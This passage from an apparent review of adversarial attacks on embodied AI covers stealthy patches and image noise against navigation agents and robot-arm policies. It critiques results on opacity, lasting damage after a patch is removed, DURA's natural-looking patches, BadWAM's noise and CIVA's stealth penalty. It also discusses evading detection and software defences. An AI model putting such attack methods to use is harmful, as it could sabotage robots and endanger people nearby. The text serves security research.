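| Bed | 94.11% | 94.11% | 94.11% | 55.8% | 46.4% |
| Chair | 100% | 100% | 83.33% | 65.2% | 47.1% |
| Sofa | 100% | 100% | 78.57% | 57.3% | 42.2% |
| Toilet | 81.25% | 75% | 56.25% | 43.3% | 27.4% |
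| Average | 94.85% | 84.44% | 72.46% | 51.9% | 31.0% |

The patch lowered average success by 22 percentage points and the camouflage lowered it by 10. Nearly all of the camouflage's effect came from the plant, where it lowered success more than the patch did. The patch did not change how often the agent found the bed.

These percentages probably rest on few runs. The bed's 94.11% fits 16 successes in 17 runs, and the sofa's 78.57% fits 11 in 14. The television's 60% could come from as few as five runs. The average is more reliable than the figure for any one object.

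SPL captures harm that the success rate misses. For N runs, it is

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Sᵢ is 1 if run i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the route the agent took. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful runs. For the television, that efficiency fell from 63% to about 25%. The agent often recovered from the attack, but it wandered through much more of the house first.

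### Opacity and the visibility of the navigation patch

In the simplest model of a translucent patch, each point of the object takes on a mixture of two colours:

visible colour = o · patch colour + (1 − o) · object colour

The opacity o, which runs from 0 to 1, works like a loose norm bound. At an opacity of 0.2, a pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255 can change by up to 51. Chen and colleagues call a patch at that opacity nearly invisible and one at 0.8 nearly opaque. They measured how often the detector missed the television at four settings, with a computed texture and with a random one.

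| Opacity | Views missed, random texture | Views missed, computed texture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24.79% | 22.31% |
| 0.4 | 21.49% | 71.90% |
| 0.6 | 15.70% | 90.91% |
| 0.8 | 29.75% | 87.60% |

The detector missed 19.01% of views with no patch, so the computed texture had almost no effect at an opacity of 0.2. Raising the opacity from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the miss rate by about 50 percentage points. Beyond 0.6, extra opacity made the patch easier to see without making the attack stronger.

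The small drop between 0.6 and 0.8 is probably noise. Chen and colleagues describe a test on 100 views not used to compute the patch, but every percentage they report is a multiple of 1/121, so the test may also have included the 20 that were. If so, the drop is a difference of four views. The overlap would hardly affect the main result, because even if the detector missed all 20 of those views, it must also have missed about 98% of the rest.

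They started their separate opacity stage at 0.6 but do not report the finished patch's opacity, so the 98% result cannot be placed on the opacity scale above.

The opacity sweep also measures attack strength but not stealth. Chen and colleagues argue that their patch looks natural by showing pictures of the clean scene, the camouflage and the patch, but nobody rated the pictures. Patches with the same opacity may differ in stealth, since a translucent patch could be quite visible on a plain black screen and hard to spot on a patterned sofa.

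The two sets of results are also hard to combine because Chen and colleagues computed the patch with the renderer Mitsuba 3 but ran the navigation tests in Habitat-Sim, which cannot show transparent materials. They note that the texture looks more visible in Habitat-Sim, so the task results seem to come from a more conspicuous patch than the one pictured as evidence of naturalness. The change of renderer may also have weakened the attack, in which case some of the gap between 98% of views and 40% of runs is not due to the agent recovering.

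This work was all done in simulation. Chen and colleagues say that printing a patch with varying opacity needs further research, and that its visibility to people in real settings should be tested.

### Damage that outlasts the patch

A searching agent can make up for a missed view by looking again, but a robot arm that has moved to the wrong place has to get back before it runs out of time. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this recovery becomes difficult for an arm in *Beyond Patch Removal*.

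They used the EDPA patch on OpenVLA-OFT, a robot policy that outputs its actions in 0.4-second batches. They first found the moment when the patch began to change the robot's actions clearly more than a random patch did. They removed the patch at that moment or a little later and let the same policy continue with a clean view for the remaining steps. They compared only runs in which the robot would have finished without an attack.

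The experiment had three controls. One replaced the patch with random colours. The other two added errors as large as those caused by the attack to the robot's actions. One of these used a new random direction each time, and the other used the same direction throughout. The table shows how often the robot still finished the task.

| Task group and time of removal | EDPA patch | Random patch | Equal errors, changing direction | Equal errors, one direction |
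|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks, at once | 77.9% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| Long tasks, after 0.4 s | 70.7% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Long tasks, after 0.8 s | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| Long tasks, after 2 s | 36.2% | 95.7% | 89.9% | 87.0% |
| Goal tasks, at once | 96.8% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Goal tasks, after 2 s | 39.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 85.4% |

A computed patch applied for two seconds did lasting damage in most runs, while equally large random errors applied for the same time did little. The size of the errors therefore can't explain the difference. Their tendency to keep pointing in the same direction can't explain it either, and Wu and colleagues did not identify the cause.

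The attack mostly delayed the robot. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended because the robot reached its step limit. With a higher limit, it might have recovered more often.

The result shortens the time an attack needs to go unnoticed. The earlier calculation for a conspicuous patch was based on someone removing it after several runs. Here, a person who spotted the patch within two seconds of its taking effect and removed it at once would still be too late in most cases. An attack with a conspicuous patch could therefore succeed before anyone reacted, at least in the first run, and camouflage would matter mainly for repeating the attack. This inference depends on tests of a single attack family, using a digital patch that Wu and colleagues could switch off instantly in a simulator.

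Defences also work better when they start early. When a version of the policy with extra training on attacked states took over 0.4 seconds after the attack began, it finished 47.4% of selected long tasks, compared with 20.5% when it took over after two seconds. The policy without this training finished 7.7%. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers keep testing after an attack ends and report the time to recovery as well as the success rate. In *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that learn to predict their surroundings, early or frequent perturbations did the most harm.

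Feedback can also make an attack fail. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that try to make a robot carry out a different task from the one it was given. The usual method records the robot doing the attacker's task, then computes a perturbation that makes the model output those actions when applied to the recorded images. But a robot under attack reaches positions that aren't in the recording, where the recorded actions may be wrong.

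In one example scene, three perturbations computed this way matched the desired actions on recorded images better than Ye and colleagues' perturbation did, but all three failed when the robot ran. Ye and colleagues' perturbation succeeded because they kept running the robot under the current perturbation and updating the desired actions for the positions it reached. This is only one scene, but it shows that ranking attacks by their loss on recorded images can give the wrong order.

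### DURA and the harmless picture

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han and colleagues introduced DURA, the clearest attempt to combine a natural-looking patch with complete task failure. The attack starts with an ordinary picture, which a diffusion model partly covers in noise and then cleans up step by step. At each step, the attack nudges the result towards a pattern that makes the robot take a chosen action, such as standing still.

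Many small nudges could carry the picture a long way from anything natural. Han and colleagues therefore first run the same process without an attack and store its intermediate states, which they call the clean anchor. Before each denoising step, they mix the attacked state with the stored one:

mixed state = (1 − w) · attacked state + w · anchor state

The anchor weight w is 0.2, so each step removes a fifth of the accumulated difference. If we ignore what the diffusion model does between steps, a constant nudge of size p can move the picture at most p/w from the anchor, which is 5p here. Halving w would double that limit. The anchor weight therefore works much like the stealth weight λ, although the size of the nudges matters just as much.

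The table shows the share of OpenVLA runs that failed in the LIBERO simulator. TMA, UPA and UADA are earlier patch attacks with no restriction on appearance.

| Patch | Access to the model | Failed runs, all tasks | Failed runs, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.5% | 46.3% |
| Harmless picture | – | 39.5% | 67.0% |
| TMA, adapted | Black-box | 42.3% | 60.0% |
| DURA | Black-box | 86.0% | 80.0% |
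| UPA | White-box | 89.7% | 96.8% |
| TMA | White-box | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| UADA | White-box | 100% | 100% |
| DURA | White-box | 100% | 100% |

With white-box access, DURA matched UADA, the strongest of the conspicuous attacks, which suggests that a natural-looking patch need not be weaker. But both attacks succeeded 100% of the time, so this test could not show any difference in strength between them. In a harder test, the researchers computed the patches on a version of the model trained on real robot data and then tested them in the simulator. TMA fell to 86.6% and UPA to 70.7%, while DURA and UADA stayed at 100%.

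The harmless picture, a useful control, raised the failure rate by 16 points without any attack, and on long tasks it caused more failures than the adapted version of TMA. That black-box rival, which DURA beat by almost 44 points, therefore did little more than put a picture in view. On long tasks, black-box DURA beat the harmless picture by only 13 points.

Han and colleagues also found that with white-box DURA, the robot's action matched the attacker's target in 82% of steps, and every run failed. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' television patch succeeded far more often on single views than on whole runs. The tasks differ because a search can succeed after one good look, whereas moving an object takes a long series of correct movements, and an arm that stands still most of the time runs out of steps.

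DURA's strength depended heavily on patch size. On LIBERO's spatial tasks, a patch covering 1% of the camera image or less had a modest effect. A 2% patch caused 77% of runs to fail, and a 5% patch caused 99% to fail. In a 224 by 224 image, those two patches would measure about 32 and 50 pixels on each side. Results varied most between repeated attempts at 2% to 3%, so the threshold isn't sharp. These percentages also don't measure how large the patch looks to a person in the room, who sees it from a different position than the camera.

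### What DURA's naturalness scores leave open

On six automatic measures, DURA was generally closer to the scene with no patch than TMA, UPA and UADA were. The measures were NIQE, SSIM, DISTS, a CLIP-based score, total variation inside the patch, and the difference in colour across its edges. Han and colleagues pasted eight patches from each attack into the same ten scenes and scored each patch together with its surroundings.

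The competing attacks weren't designed to look natural, so scoring better than them on naturalness shows little. The harmless picture would have been a better comparison because it could show how much the attack reduced naturalness, but the scores don't include it. The CLIP measure is also problematic because it rates whether an image looks more like a "natural photo" or a "synthetic photo", and the scenes come from a simulator.

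Han and colleagues did not have people rate the patches. They also kept the anchor weight at 0.2 throughout, so they did not measure how attack strength changes as the patch stays closer to the original picture. They did vary computing time and the number of queries to the robot's model, which shows the trade-off between attack strength and effort.

Their tests on a real arm are demonstrations without a success rate. A printed patch stopped the arm while it was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm resumed when they took the patch away and stopped again when they brought it back. Wu and colleagues found lasting damage, but with a different kind of attack. An arm that has only stood still can continue from where it was if it has time left, while an arm that has gone astray must first find its way back.

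Printed patches can cause robots to fail at tasks. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed patch cut a real robot arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. These figures measure only attack strength, so they don't help establish whether a printed patch can be both strong and ordinary-looking.

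A natural appearance might also help an attack evade software defences. DURA still worked after simple cleaning of the camera image, and OpenVLA failed 90% of the time even with heavy JPEG compression. Han and colleagues did not test DURA against a defence that looks for the patch itself. *RECLAIM* (2026), which locates and treats suspicious regions, raised task success under the conspicuous UADA patch from zero to 52.92%. DURA could do better than UADA against RECLAIM if RECLAIM relies on features that natural pictures lack, but that needs a direct test.

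Finally, the robot's behavior can expose a patch that blends into the scene. Someone who sees an arm freeze over a basket has a reason to look around the workspace and may study a picture they would otherwise have ignored. Stealth measures computed from a still image cannot account for this. An attack that slows the robot slightly might go unnoticed for longer than one that stops it every time, even with the same patch.

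### Faint noise over the whole camera image

An attacker who controls the camera feed doesn't need to place anything in the room. In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) tested this kind of attack on world-action models, which learn to predict both how a scene will change and what the robot should do. The black-box attack recomputes faint noise over the whole image each time the robot plans its next movements.

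Li and colleagues varied the norm bound ε for two such models, Joint and IDM, on LIBERO. They used pixel values from −1 to 1, so the second column gives the bound on the more familiar scale.

| Bound ε | Approximate change out of 255 | Task success, Joint | Task success, IDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| 0.06 | 8 | 63.0% | 67.0% |
| 0.20 | 26 | 0% | 0% |

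The attack was clearly weaker when it was fainter, as measured by whether the robot finished its task. It had almost no effect at the faintest setting, and the robot failed every run at the setting with the loosest limit on visibility.

In a control for the middle row, random noise with the same bound of 0.06 left success at 71.0% for Joint and 75.2% for IDM. Random noise alone accounts for about three quarters of the drop, and the computed pattern adds only about eight points. Li and colleagues describe random noise as much weaker than their attack, but most of the damage at this setting comes from these models' poor tolerance of any noise. They report no random control at 0.20, so ordinary image corruption could also explain much of the complete failure there.

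Even those eight points may partly reflect a difference in the size of the perturbations. The random noise was spread evenly between −ε and ε, so the average size of its changes was ε/2. A computed pattern tends to have more values near the limit, so it can be larger overall under the same ε.

Access to the model's gradients made more difference. With it, a single pattern computed at the start of each run lowered success to 49.2% and 52.8% at the same bound. The tasks mattered too. On RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, the attack used in the sweep lowered success by only 6.3 points for Joint and 16.4 for IDM. Attacks with the same ε can therefore do very different amounts of damage.

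Across the tests, small changes to the planned actions accumulated over time, and they accumulated more in runs that failed. In one example, the robot began with a sensible approach, then drifted off course, knocked over nearby objects and failed to grasp the second item. Li and colleagues also found that an attack can keep the model's predicted future closer to normal with little loss of strength, as long as it doesn't give that aim too much weight.

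All the tests were digital and simulated. The researchers avoided using a physical robot because they couldn't limit what it might do if it failed. The simulator waited while the attack computed each perturbation, which took about 3 to 31 seconds depending on the number of queries. Li and colleagues caution that these times come from unoptimised research code. At similar speeds, though, a real robot would pause before every group of movements, and people nearby could notice the pauses even if they couldn't see the noise.

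### A perceptual penalty at equal ε

Adding a stealth loss while holding ε fixed should, in principle, make an attack less visible, though possibly weaker. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this on agents that play a game or control a simulated body. It compares its own attack with five earlier ones, all with a bound of 24 out of 255. Only one of the five, Illusory, has a perceptual penalty, which rises with the visible difference between the attacked image and the clean image expected at that moment. The table gives the share of its normal score that the agent lost, followed by SSIM.

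| Attack | Walking: loss | Walking: SSIM | Pong: loss | Pong: SSIM | Crafter: loss | Crafter: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusory, with penalty | 16.5% | 0.445 | 23.8% | 0.599 | 19.8% | 0.495 |
| MAD | 1.8% | 0.748 | 66.7% | 0.864 | 19.8% | 0.874 |
| UAP-RL | 23.3% | 0.656 | 14.3% | 0.344 | 29.7% | 0.527 |
| PA-AD | 17.4% | 0.350 | 19.1% | 0.697 | 19.8% | 0.478 |
| DAPGD | 18.8% | 0.501 | 9.5% | 0.719 | 9.9% | 0.529 |

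The penalty gave no advantage in visual stealth, as Illusory ranked fourth of the five attacks on SSIM in every test. Illusory was not consistently weaker than the four unpenalised attacks either. On Pong, it did more damage than three of them, though MAD did more damage than Illusory and had a higher SSIM.

This comparison doesn't show that perceptual penalties fail, because the five attacks use different attack losses. Wang and colleagues also give no value for Illusory's stealth weight λ, which may have been very small, and Illusory's penalty may not favour the same images as SSIM. Isolating the penalty's effect would require running Illusory both with λ at zero and with λ above zero. The sample is also small, at five episodes per attack. Every average score on Pong is a whole number, which would be unlikely if the five episodes had different scores.

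The same results are another reason not to judge an attack by its effect on individual steps, since many changed actions are harmless while a few at critical moments can lose a game. On Crafter, a survival game, UAP-RL changed the agent's actions the least but reduced its performance three times as much as DAPGD, which changed them the most and did the least damage.

Wang and colleagues' own attack allows a cleaner comparison because they tested it with and without one component. Viewers of a video could notice flickering noise even if each frame looks acceptable, so they averaged each perturbation with the previous ones. In the walking test, this cut the average change in the noise between frames from 1.75 to 0.65 and raised SSIM from 0.675 to 0.710, while the loss in the agent's score fell only from 26.84% to 26.07%. By these measures, averaging made the attack stealthier and barely weakened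 it. However, the picture is still visibly altered at an SSIM of about 0.7, and nobody watched the videos to see whether less flicker made the attack harder to notice.
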